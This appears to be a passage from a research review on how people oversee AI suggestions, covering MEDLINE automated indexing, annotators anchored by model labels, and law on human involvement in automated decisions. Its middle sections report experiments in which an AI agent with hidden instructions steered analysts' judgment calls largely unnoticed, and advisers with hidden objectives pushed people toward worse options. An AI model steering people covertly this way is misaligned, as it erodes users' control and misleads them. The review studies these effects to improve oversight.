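Human indexers have now largely stopped making those decisions. In 2022 the library was preparing sets of human-indexed articles for retraining. Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues (2026) note in *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025* that MTIX needs human curation to learn new headings. A company that automates its tagging would likewise need to keep paying people to tag some columns by hand.

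### Two measurements of the same software

In 2022 NLM staff gave two sets of accuracy figures for the software that MTIX later replaced.

| How people chose the headings | Articles | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curators corrected the software's headings | About 20,000 | About 94% | 86% |
| Indexers had indexed the articles earlier | About 500,000 | 79–80% | 52–60% |

Staff said recall was lower mainly because the earlier indexers had used the full text, while the curators judged the headings against only the title and abstract.

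This doesn't readily explain the gap in precision. Some of the software's extra headings were probably reasonable ones that the original indexer didn't choose, since two people often choose different headings. But the curators may also have accepted headings they wouldn't have chosen themselves, as Argo's curators seem to have done. The two comparisons also used different articles, so they can't show how much each cause contributed.

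Librarians have since tested the same software independently. In *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts*, Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues (2025) took a random sample of records from early 2023 that no curator had reviewed. Two librarians read each title and abstract and wrote down the main concepts before seeing the software's headings. Of 711 records, 53% had headings that covered the main concepts, and 43% lacked a significant concept altogether. One article described a video to educate children about chronic urticaria, a skin condition. It had no heading for education but had one for copper, probably because the disease's abbreviation resembles copper's chemical symbol.

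These results sound much worse than a recall of 86%, but the two can be compatible. If an article has four main concepts and the software catches each with a probability of 86%, independently of the others, the chance that it catches all four is

0.86⁴ ≈ 0.55.

It would then miss at least one concept in 45% of articles. Recall is measured over individual headings, while the librarians counted whole records, and one missing heading can keep a searcher from finding an article.

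The study didn't test human indexers in the same way, so it can't show that they would have done better. Giustini and colleagues reviewed 64 publications on the subject and concluded that MTIX is a marked improvement but not yet fully equivalent to human indexing.

### Errors that users don't report

The NLM also reported that it had indexed more than two million articles since the start of 2021 and received only 147 queries about possible errors. The small number of queries is weak evidence of accuracy, because searchers can't report a missing heading on an article they never see, and the librarians' sample suggests that such omissions were common.

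Wrong headings are easier to see. *Sometimes the apple does fall far from the tree* (Wilson, 2025) checked 1,705 articles that the software had filed under apple trees and found that 135 (7.9%) weren't about apples. Most of these used the word in a figure of speech, and one referred to Isaac Newton.

A missing heading can do more harm when another rule depends on it. Researchers reviewing the evidence on a treatment often use a filter that removes articles with an animal heading and no "Humans" heading. *Filtering failure* (Askin, Ostapyk and Epp, 2025) found that this filter wrongly removed human studies at nearly twice the rate for automatically indexed records as for manually indexed ones, and randomised trials in people at seven times the rate. A review could therefore leave out a relevant trial without anyone noticing, just as a masking rule leaves cust_ref readable if nobody has tagged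 it.

### Removing the approval step openly

For years the NLM kept a substantial human step in indexing, even though articles had to wait. It disclosed the change when it dropped that step, and it labels a record "Automated" if software alone chose the headings and "Curated" if a person reviewed them. Users have been able to search PubMed by these labels since 2023.

Because unreviewed records were labelled, outsiders such as Amar-Zifkin and colleagues could find and check them. If the library had instead asked indexers to approve every record in a few seconds, all the records would have been marked as approved by a person, and librarians would have had no simple way to pick out the unchecked ones. Searchers would also have had less reason to add ordinary words to their searches in case a heading was missing.

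The library could still be more open about what its curators change. In *Characterizing curation*, Garlock and Amar-Zifkin (2026) followed 25,439 new PubMed records and saw 1,084 move from "Automated" to "Curated". The headings changed in only 23% of those. The headings in the rest may already have been right, or the curators may have missed errors. PubMed doesn't show users which headings changed, so Garlock and Amar-Zifkin had to download the records repeatedly to find out.

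A company whose stewards approve descriptions in five seconds each could follow the library's example and label the descriptions as automated and unreviewed. The stewards could then spend their time independently reviewing a random sample and checking the riskiest columns, such as those that may hold personal data.

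## Annotators who check AI-suggested labels

Companies that build AI models train and test them on large sets of labelled examples. People called annotators used to write all the labels themselves, but now an AI model often proposes each label and an annotator checks it. The curation trials were small, but researchers studying annotators can recruit hundreds or thousands of people online and decide in advance which suggestions will be wrong.

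### Emissions figures from company reports

Beck and colleagues showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly read from it, for one year and one "scope", such as the company's direct emissions or those from the electricity it buys. Participants marked each figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, imitating mistakes that language models make on such tables, and experts had already established the right answers.

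The experiment randomly varied three things.

| What varied | The two versions | Effect on later answers |
|---|---|---|
| Work needed to reject a figure | Click "incorrect", or also type the correct value | Fewer rejections when people had to type |
| First three suggestions | All right, or all wrong | No clear effect |
| Bonus | None, or £0.75 for the most accurate 10% | No clear effect |

The results cover only the last seven tables, for which everyone saw the same four wrong and three right suggestions. Accepting every suggestion would have given a score of 43%, and rejecting every one would have given 57%. Participants scored about 67%, although they spent an average of 48 seconds on each of these tables.

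People who had to type a value missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Beck and colleagues emphasise the missed errors in the abstract of the version they published in April 2026 and don't mention accuracy. Accuracy was slightly higher when people had to type, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared in a model that adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time on the task. Neither result suggests that the extra work made the final data worse.

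The effect of such a requirement depends on how many suggestions are wrong. Suppose it raises the miss rate by x and lowers the overcorrection rate by y. If w is again the share of wrong suggestions, the total number of errors falls when

(1 − w) × y > w × x.

For total errors to fall in the experiment, where w was 4/7, y had to be more than a third larger than x. In a catalog where 10% of suggestions are wrong, y only has to be more than a ninth of x. Making stewards type a replacement for every tag they reject could therefore reduce total errors while leaving more wrong tags in place, including some that expose personal data. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group only judge the suggestions and another correct the ones the first group rejects.

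The null results for the bonus and the first three suggestions are harder to interpret. The bonus was small, and only one person in ten could win it. Three suggestions may also be too few to form a habit. Participants took about nine minutes on average to finish the ten tables, far less than even Skitka's simulated flights, so their attention had little time to fade.

### Which errors people caught, and who caught them

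Participants caught 82% of misspelled figures, such as those with a wrong digit, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or scope. They caught only 31% of errors that required applying one of the rules for what counts as a valid figure, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

Most participants made the opposite mistake on one suggestion, rejecting it although it was correct. Only 21% handled it correctly, which required knowing that there are two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity.

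These low figures may partly reflect the difficulty of particular tables. Still, a wrong tag on cust_ref would resemble the rule errors more than the misspellings, because nothing on the screen looks out of place and the steward has to know that a bare number can count as personal data. A company that tests its reviewers with obvious typing mistakes would probably overestimate how well they catch wrong tags.

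In the emissions experiment, attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Among participants who had answered a survey about AI and automation a week before the task, those with more favourable views missed more errors and were less accurate. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* similarly found that people who accepted biased advice more freely reported more trust in medical AI (a correlation of 0.35). Those participants answered after using the AI, so the experience could have shaped their trust. The earlier survey in the emissions experiment avoids this problem.

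Beck and colleagues warn that AI researchers may overlook errors when they evaluate their own systems, because they tend to like the technology. The same could apply to the team that chose a company's catalog software.

However, the sceptical reviewers in the experiment also rejected more correct figures. They did better overall when more than half the suggestions were wrong, but in a catalog where only 2% are wrong, the same habit could do more harm than good. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show whether the suggestions helped or hurt overall.

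### Labels without a single right answer

The emissions tables had definite answers, but many labels depend on interpretation. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) hired 410 annotators to label quotes from recorded community conversations. In one set, New Yorkers talked about COVID-19 and vaccines, and annotators chose from 20 themes, such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Five annotators read each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

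Some annotators saw no suggestions. Others saw suggested themes from OpenAI's GPT-4 or Meta's Llama 3.1 listed beside the quote, and others saw GPT-4's suggestions as highlighted options on the form.

The suggestions didn't save time. Annotators took 54 seconds per New York quote without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, though those with suggestions also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators with suggestions felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, but they did no better on simple comprehension checks.

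Annotators who saw a model's suggestions chose labels much closer to the model's. The majority's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% on average without suggestions, and by 81% to 87% with GPT-4's suggestions, depending on how the screen presented them. Llama's suggestions had a smaller but still large effect.

This could change the conclusions people draw from the data. Unassisted annotators found the theme "Basing decisions on data" in four quotes and "Getting back to normal" in 16. Annotators who saw GPT-4's list found the first theme in 19 quotes, which made it as common as the second. A health department planning a vaccine campaign might then emphasize statistics much more.

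The assisted labels aren't necessarily worse. GPT-4's suggestions may have included themes that tired annotators had overlooked, and agreement among unassisted annotators was only low to medium. But the experiment had no independent standard for judging which labels were better. It also used crowdworkers, and Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether specialists would resist the suggestions more.

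### How a model can raise its own score

Developers often test a model against human labels. If the annotators saw the model's suggestions while labeling, the model's score can rise even though the model hasn't improved.

Suppose stewards who saw no suggestions would tag 20 of 100 columns as personal data. The model also tags 20, but only 10 are the same columns. The stewards then make a second answer key by reviewing the model's tags. They accept six of the ten tags they wouldn't have chosen themselves, and they add only four of the ten columns the model missed.

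| Columns | Number | In the independent key | In the reviewed key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both would tag | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Only the model would tag | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Only the stewards would tag | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Total in the key | | 20 | 20 |

The model matches 10 of the 20 columns in the independent key, so its precision, recall and F-score are all 0.50. It matches 16 of the 20 in the reviewed key, which gives it an F-score of 0.80. In general, if the two original lists are equally long and reviewers settle a share s of each kind of disagreement in the model's favour, a score of F becomes

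F + s × (1 − F).

With F = 0.50 and s = 0.6, this gives 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.80.

Schroeder and colleagues measured a rise of about this size. GPT-4's average F-score was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79. For the theme "Health Education & Support", GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76. Under the simple formula, the average rises would mean that annotators settled about 60% of disagreements in the model's favour, though averages over 20 themes don't fit the formula's assumptions exactly.

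A contaminated key can also make a company choose the wrong model. Suppose a new model tags exactly the 20 columns the stewards would have chosen on their own. Only 14 of those columns are tagged in the reviewed key, so the model's F-score is 0.70. The old model scores 0.80 on the same key, so the company might reject a much better replacement.

Using a second AI model to check the labels may not solve this, because two models can make the same mistake. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more (0.62) than either agreed with the unassisted annotators.

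Independent human labels have faults too. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) notes that fully manual test sets tend to contain many errors, because experts get no support with complicated criteria. It proposes that people make the judgments and the language model only match statements that mean the same thing. A master set of columns, like the sets census offices used to test coders, could serve as a more accurate answer key if the company kept it out of the model's training data.

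### Does it matter that the suggestion came from an AI?

Telling annotators that the themes came from an AI made no notable difference to how helpful they found them. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether the stated source affects corrections. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. Some read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an algorithm had.

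The suggested mark of 5 was always three points off. In one version the student had four of five answers right and deserved an 8, and in the other the student had one right and deserved a 2. A checklist showed which answers were right, so teachers could work out the fair mark before giving their own.

| Fair mark | Average distance from it, "colleague" | Average distance from it, "algorithm" |
|---|---|---|
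| 8 (the 5 was too harsh) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 2 (the 5 was too lenient) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected harsh marks less when they believed the marks came from an algorithm. The raw difference was about 14%, and it grew to 22% after adjustment for the teachers' characteristics. For lenient marks, this belief made no significant difference.

The label accounts for only 0.2 to 0.3 points, while the teachers' marks were on average 1.4 to 1.9 points away from the fair mark. Much of that distance may be anchoring, which would affect teachers whoever had proposed the 5. Some may be ordinary disagreement about marking, which can't be separated from anchoring because no group graded these exercises without seeing a 5. If anchoring is the main cause, hiding that a tag came from an AI won't make stewards much better at correcting it.

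Goulas and colleagues attribute the effect on harsh marks mainly to teachers' views of the algorithm's ability. This explanation is doubtful because teachers rated the algorithm as less able than the colleague in both versions. They also gave these ratings after marking the exercise, so they may have been partly justifying what they had already done.

### Giving good advice too little weight

Experts can also rely too little on AI suggestions. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions didn't improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information.

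The second mistake matters for data tags as well. Suppose cust_ref is equally likely to be personal or not before anyone looks at it, and its name alone raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. If the steward and the AI both judge by the name without opening the customer table, their agreement adds no evidence, and the odds stay at 4 to 1. A steward who counts the AI's opinion as separate evidence would wrongly raise the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%.

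A reviewer can therefore give the AI too little weight when they disagree with it and too much when they agree. Telling stewards to "trust the AI less" would address only the second problem and could make the first worse. Showing them the evidence the AI used would be more useful, because they could then tell whether that evidence includes anything they haven't seen.

### What happens to "I don't know"

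A steward who can't tell whether the cust_ref column contains personal data should be able to say so and pass the question to someone who knows the customer table. An accept-or-reject screen doesn't give her that choice. Adding an "unsure" button might help, but people may rarely use it once they have seen the AI's suggestion.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They typed their answers and could always write "I don't know" or leave the box blank. The researchers chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong.

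In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could ask one. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as suggestions do in most data catalogs. Half the participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

| | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 35% | 27% |
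| AI's answer shown, no money at stake | 1% | 7% |
| No AI, money at stake | 39% | 27% |
| AI's answer shown, money at stake | 7% | 14% |

Participants who saw the AI's answer attempted more questions but got fewer right, so they must have given up some correct answers of their own. Confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale when AI was available and no money was at stake, in the one experiment that measured it.

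When they could lose money, people who saw the AI's answer doubled their share of correct answers to 14%, but they still seldom declined to answer and got about 79% wrong. They lost an average of 6.5 cents per question, while those without AI lost less than one cent. Anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

The effect would probably be a different size in a good catalog, because Marcoccia and colleagues didn't test a reliable AI. When an AI is usually right, it makes sense to answer more questions after seeing its suggestion. Their participants also had to think of typing "unsure" themselves, whereas a visible button might remind people that they can decline.

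A company shouldn't assume its stewards are sure just because they don't press the "unsure" button. Before showing the suggestion, it could ask them whether they have enough information to decide, at least for a random sample of columns. If stewards answer "no" for 20% of columns before the suggestion and press "unsure" for 2% after it, the suggestion has either given them useful evidence or merely made them feel informed. Someone then has to check those columns to find out which. Managers would also have to count an "unsure" as finished work, because a steward with a weekly target will otherwise guess.

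### Labelling first and seeing the model's answer later

Some annotation projects now hide the model's output until a person has made a first judgment. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes one at the language-learning company Duolingo. Annotators labelled short texts in 11 languages according to what they revealed about the speaker, such as whether the speaker was a parent or a vegetarian. A senior expert then reviewed some of the cases where the annotator and the model disagreed, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

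*When Models Disagree* (2026) used a similar order for public comments on a US food-benefits rule. An annotator gave each of 40 comments a label in their own words and copied a short quote to support it. The annotator saw labels from four AI models only after submitting these.

This order still lets the model help find what people miss. When Gao and colleagues compared the project's older human labels with the revised ones, the older labels were usually right, but for most attributes the annotators had missed many cases, often about half. The model found some of these, including an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggests the speaker is a vegetarian. The comparison probably exaggerates how much people miss, because the researchers picked many of the texts because the model and the older labels disagreed on them.

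Neither project had a comparison group that saw the model's labels first, so they don't show how much labelling before seeing them improved the result. In the heart-sound experiment, committing to an answer first didn't help physicians. Annotators may do better if a second person settles the disagreements, as in the Duolingo project, but that person also sees the model's label and may be drawn towards it.

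If the software saved stewards' first answers before showing them the model's suggestions, even for a small sample of columns, the company would have a test set that the suggestions hadn't influenced.

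## Analysts who followed an AI agent's randomly assigned preferences

Some governance decisions have no right answer to check a reviewer against. Suppose the retailer with the cust_ref column needs an official definition of "active customer". Marketing counts anyone who has bought something in the past 12 months, while finance uses the past 90 days. Both definitions are defensible, but they produce very different totals, and every later report will depend on the one that enters the catalog.

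If an AI system proposes the 12-month definition and the steward accepts it, researchers can measure how far the suggestion changed her choice, much as Schroeder and colleagues did for subjective labels. They can't calculate her miss rate, because there are no wrong suggestions for her to miss. Her acceptance rate doesn't show the suggestion's effect either, because she might have chosen 12 months anyway.

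### A coin flip for every decision

In October 2026, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin reported a randomised trial in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effect of a programme or treatment. Each practitioner worked with Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic that writes and runs code. According to Anthropic's summary of the trial, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), the researchers wanted to test the assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

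Participants played the lead analyst of a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend whether to extend it to every farm or stop it. The board wanted a gain of about 3–4%, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial. The analysts faced five decisions, each with two defensible options.

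| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare productivity levels, adjusted for other differences | Compare changes over time |
| Farms to cover | All members | Only farms enrolled in the service |
| Weighting | By production | Every farm equally |
| Recommendation | Extend the service | Stop it |

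For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, never falsify data, and change its view if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips.

### What the flip rate measures

For any one decision, call the two options A and B. The flip rate is

(share choosing A when the agent favours A) − (share choosing A when the agent favours B).

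Suppose 80% of analysts would choose yield per hectare without any AI. An agent that always favoured yield per hectare would then get 80% agreement without influencing anyone. When a coin flip decides which measure the agent favours, half the analysts get an agent that favours the other measure. If the agent has no influence, 80% of both groups still choose yield per hectare, so the flip rate is zero and agreement with the agent averages 50%. Because the coin flip is unrelated to the analysts' experience or the merits of the options, any gap between the groups beyond chance variation must come from the agent.

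Over the four analytical decisions, Herdagdelen and colleagues measured an average flip rate of 72 percentage points (p < 0.001), and the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. These are two descriptions of one result. When the coin favours each option equally often,

agreement = 50% + flip rate / 2 = 50% + 36% = 86%.

If no analyst chose an option just to defy the agent, the agent's randomly assigned preference determined 72% of the decisions. Analysts would have made the other 28% the same way whichever option the agent preferred, and half of those matched its preference by chance.

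The sample was small, but the effect is too large for that to matter much. If all 200 decisions, four from each of 50 people, were independent, the 95% interval around the 86% would be roughly 81% to 91%. One person's decisions are probably related, though, and counting each person as a single observation widens the interval to about 76% to 96%, still far above 50%.

### The final recommendation

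The agent's direct influence on the recommendation was weaker. Its assigned preference moved the choice between extending and stopping the service by 17 points (p = 0.069). Applying the usual approximation to that p-value gives a range from no effect to about 35 points. The agent's preference also seemed to make analysts more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but this 23-point difference was even less certain (p = 0.110).

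However, the coin flips for the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The 82% is a rough figure, because the analysis was exploratory and had only 50 people for 16 possible combinations of coin flips. But it is easy to see how the earlier decisions could change the recommendation. If one measure of productivity shows a gain of 5% and another shows 2%, the choice of measure decides whether the service passes the board's threshold.

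A manager at the retailer could be in the same position. She may decide herself whether to keep a loyalty scheme, based on a report of how many active customers it retains. If the AI determined the definition of "active customer" months earlier, it may also have shaped much of her decision.

### Views they already held, and reasons they gave afterwards

Analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them, according to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article on the trial. That was 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed (p < 0.001). But the agent stated its preference first in 77% of decisions, so the 60% figure probably rests on a few dozen cases.

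In their written justifications, 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. The analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, yet more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

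The 15% is weaker evidence of hidden influence than it looks. The researchers asked people to justify their choices, and a person who finds an argument convincing will naturally give that argument without saying where she heard it. Still, people can be sincerely wrong about what influenced them. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which manipulated listing prices swayed estate agents with years of experience as much as students, but the agents mostly denied it while the students admitted it.

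The effect for an auditor is the same whether the analysts were unaware of the influence or just didn't think to mention it. The decision record that Akhtar and Freeman propose for data catalogs would include the steward's reasons. If she takes those reasons from the AI, a well-argued record can look like independent judgment.

### Persuasion and control

When both options are defensible, choosing the one with a good argument behind it isn't an error. The analysts knew their methods but were new to farming, so it was sensible to listen to an agent that had worked through the data. Some may not have cared which measure they used, and for them, letting the agent choose was a reasonable way to save time.

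But good arguments alone don't explain the result. Analysts with the same data and task made opposite choices depending on the agent's randomly assigned preference, because each had heard the best case for a different option. Cornelißen reports that the researchers attribute the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option". The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the alternative, and in 39% of decisions the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

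The trial therefore shows that the analysts had formal control but used little of it. They could have overruled the agent at any point without penalty, but for most analytical decisions, the agent's randomly assigned preference predicted the outcome better than the analyst's identity did.

An analyst who ignored every argument would have a flip rate of zero, so zero wouldn't be the ideal. An analyst who heard both cases before choosing could use everything the agent knew and still have a low flip rate.

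The agent may have improved the analysts' work, and the trial doesn't show that they chose badly. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The random assignment didn't cover this comparison, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. If the agent did improve the work, a company could get sounder analyses while losing control of the judgment calls, and a reviewer looking for mistakes wouldn't notice that loss.

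Being persuaded is also safe only if the options are equally defensible. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday financial and emotional decisions. Some advisers had a hidden objective to promote a worse option. These advisers multiplied the odds that people preferred that option by roughly five to eight, and most people still called them helpful. The participants weren't experts judging work in their own field, but an analyst who hears only one side can't easily tell whether the case is slanted.

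### When everyone uses the same agent

Agents can favor certain options even when nobody assigns them preferences. Cornelißen reports that without the hidden instructions, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs.

Suppose analysts working alone would split evenly between two definitions of "active customer". Two of them would then agree half the time. If both use an agent with the same fixed preference, and its influence is as strong as in the trial, 86% of analysts will choose its definition. The chance that two of them agree becomes

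0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76.

If a company asked a second analyst to confirm the first one's definition using the same agent, the second opinion would come largely from that agent, but the company would probably still take the analysts' agreement as support. According to IT之家, Herdagdelen and colleagues warn of this kind of false consensus, including in AI safety research.

They suggest that agents present the strongest arguments for both options or ask for the user's view first. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, proposes a similar standing instruction for the agent to point out each judgment call and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. The trial didn't test either remedy. Asking first may not be enough, because analysts often dropped a view they already held.

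### How far the result carries

The researchers told the agent to take a side, and an agent without such instructions might argue less firmly and have less influence. The study used only one task, with synthetic data and a fictional client. Just under a third of the analysts had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. A steward who has worked at the retailer for ten years probably has firmer views on its customers than these analysts had on farms, and she will have to work with the definition afterwards.

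More experience may not help, though. IT之家 reports that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI didn't reliably reduce the agent's influence, although 50 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals used an AI agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the output, even if they finished less. Both results can be right, because expertise helps people find mistakes, and there is no mistake to find when both options are defensible.

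Herdagdelen and colleagues publicly registered their analysis plan, but only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan in advance prevents researchers from choosing the analysis that gives the best result. The late registration casts little doubt on an effect of 72 points, but it is another reason to be cautious about the borderline results on the recommendation. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic, which sells the agent, and the third was in its fellowship programme. If that biased them, it would probably make the agent's influence look smaller.

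### Does using agents erode the skills that oversight needs?

The trial's analysts deferred to the agent within about an hour, too soon for their skills to have faded. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that the problem gets worse with long use.

The first part of their argument is about design. An agent carries out a long series of steps and asks a person to approve plans she had no part in making, so she has to follow its work closely enough to know when to step in. If she approves fluent summaries because she is tired, and developers then train the agent on her approvals, it learns to produce summaries that are easy to approve. Ataccama's feedback loop for catalog suggestions has a similar weakness.

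People who stop doing a task themselves also get worse at judging it, and the better the system is, the less practice they get before a rare failure when they have to step in. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation.

The design argument fits the experiments on automation bias. The evidence for lasting skill loss is thinner. Mitchell and colleagues present no new data. They cite a study that recorded weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with a chatbot, but it didn't measure oversight or performance at work. They also cite a doctor's blog post about giving up AI note-taking, a programmer's blog post and an anonymous Reddit post. These posts show that some people feel the problem, but not how common it is.

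A Polish study they cite offers more direct evidence. Doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began routinely using AI to help find growths, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI afterward. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) treats this drop as a signal that needs confirming, because a before-and-after comparison can't separate the AI's effect from other changes, such as a different mix of patients.

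A Norwegian trial didn't find the same decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
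| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results changed significantly from the first period to the last, but a small loss is still possible. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval runs from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The decline in the Polish study was a 27% fall in the odds, just outside that range, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth. Three of the less experienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period.

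Neither study tested work much like a data steward's. The colonoscopy software highlights possible growths while the doctor keeps searching, so the doctor still practises most of the skill. An agent that drafts a definition, writes the query and explains the result leaves a steward much less to practise. Stewards could therefore lose skill faster than doctors, but nobody seems to have measured this.

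Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They also argue that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. The first point is a good reason to expect agents to be harder to oversee, but it doesn't show that people's skills decline.

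One of their remedies is for people to do the underlying task regularly without AI. A steward might write a few definitions each month before seeing the AI's draft, which would mean going back to the customer tables and asking marketing and finance what they count.

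## When the law counts an approval as a human decision

Most laws on automated decisions apply only to decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job. Suppose the retailer also lets customers pay in instalments. An AI system scores each applicant and recommends approval or refusal, and an employee confirms the recommendation with a click. If the law treats a refusal as the employee's own decision, the applicant may lose rights she would have if it counted as automated.

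### Human involvement under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it has to let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result.

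The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a person at the end of the process, however little that person does. In guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that a company can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement" and that the oversight has to be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If the retailer's employee routinely confirms whatever the system recommends, the refusals are still solely automated.

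*Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), draws a similar distinction between a person with real influence over a decision and one who simply applies the system's output. Companies often misjudge which of these they have. Most of the employers the ICO looked at thought their recruitment software only supported decisions made by people, but the evidence indicated that they were using it to make solely automated decisions.

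These tests cover the reviewer's authority, competence and conduct. They don't set a maximum miss rate, so an employee who reads every file and still accepts most of the wrong recommendations could pass.

### The SCHUFA judgment

A decision can also involve two organisations, one that calculates a score and one that acts on it. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that supplies banks with scores predicting whether people will repay. TLT's *SCHUFA case* recounts that a German bank refused a woman a loan because of her score. She asked SCHUFA to erase data about her and to explain how it had calculated the score, but it gave her only a general outline of the calculation, citing trade secrecy.

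In *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. On a narrow reading of Article 22, SCHUFA would have made no decision, because it had only sent the bank a number. The woman would then have had no right to an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank, which did owe her one, didn't know how SCHUFA calculated its scores.

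The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that the prohibition applies even if nobody invokes it. The ruling didn't by itself make SCHUFA's scoring unlawful, because national law can authorise automated decisions. The law firm Michalsons notes that the case went back to the German court to decide whether German law does so.

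The judgment leaves open how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly". It also concerned a score from an outside company. The gap the Court worried about is smaller if the retailer calculates its own scores, because it can then explain both the score and the refusal. But a retailer that buys scores can't assume that its employee's approval keeps the supplier outside Article 22.

### What the AI Act requires of oversight

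The EU's AI Act regulates certain AI systems whether or not a person makes the final decision. Its strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including many that companies use for hiring or for assessing people's creditworthiness. The retailer's scoring system would probably count as high-risk.

Article 14 requires the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or has it developed under its own name, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider either builds the oversight measures into the system or specifies which ones the customer should put in place. The people assigned to oversight must be able to:

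- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article names, especially when the system makes recommendations
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

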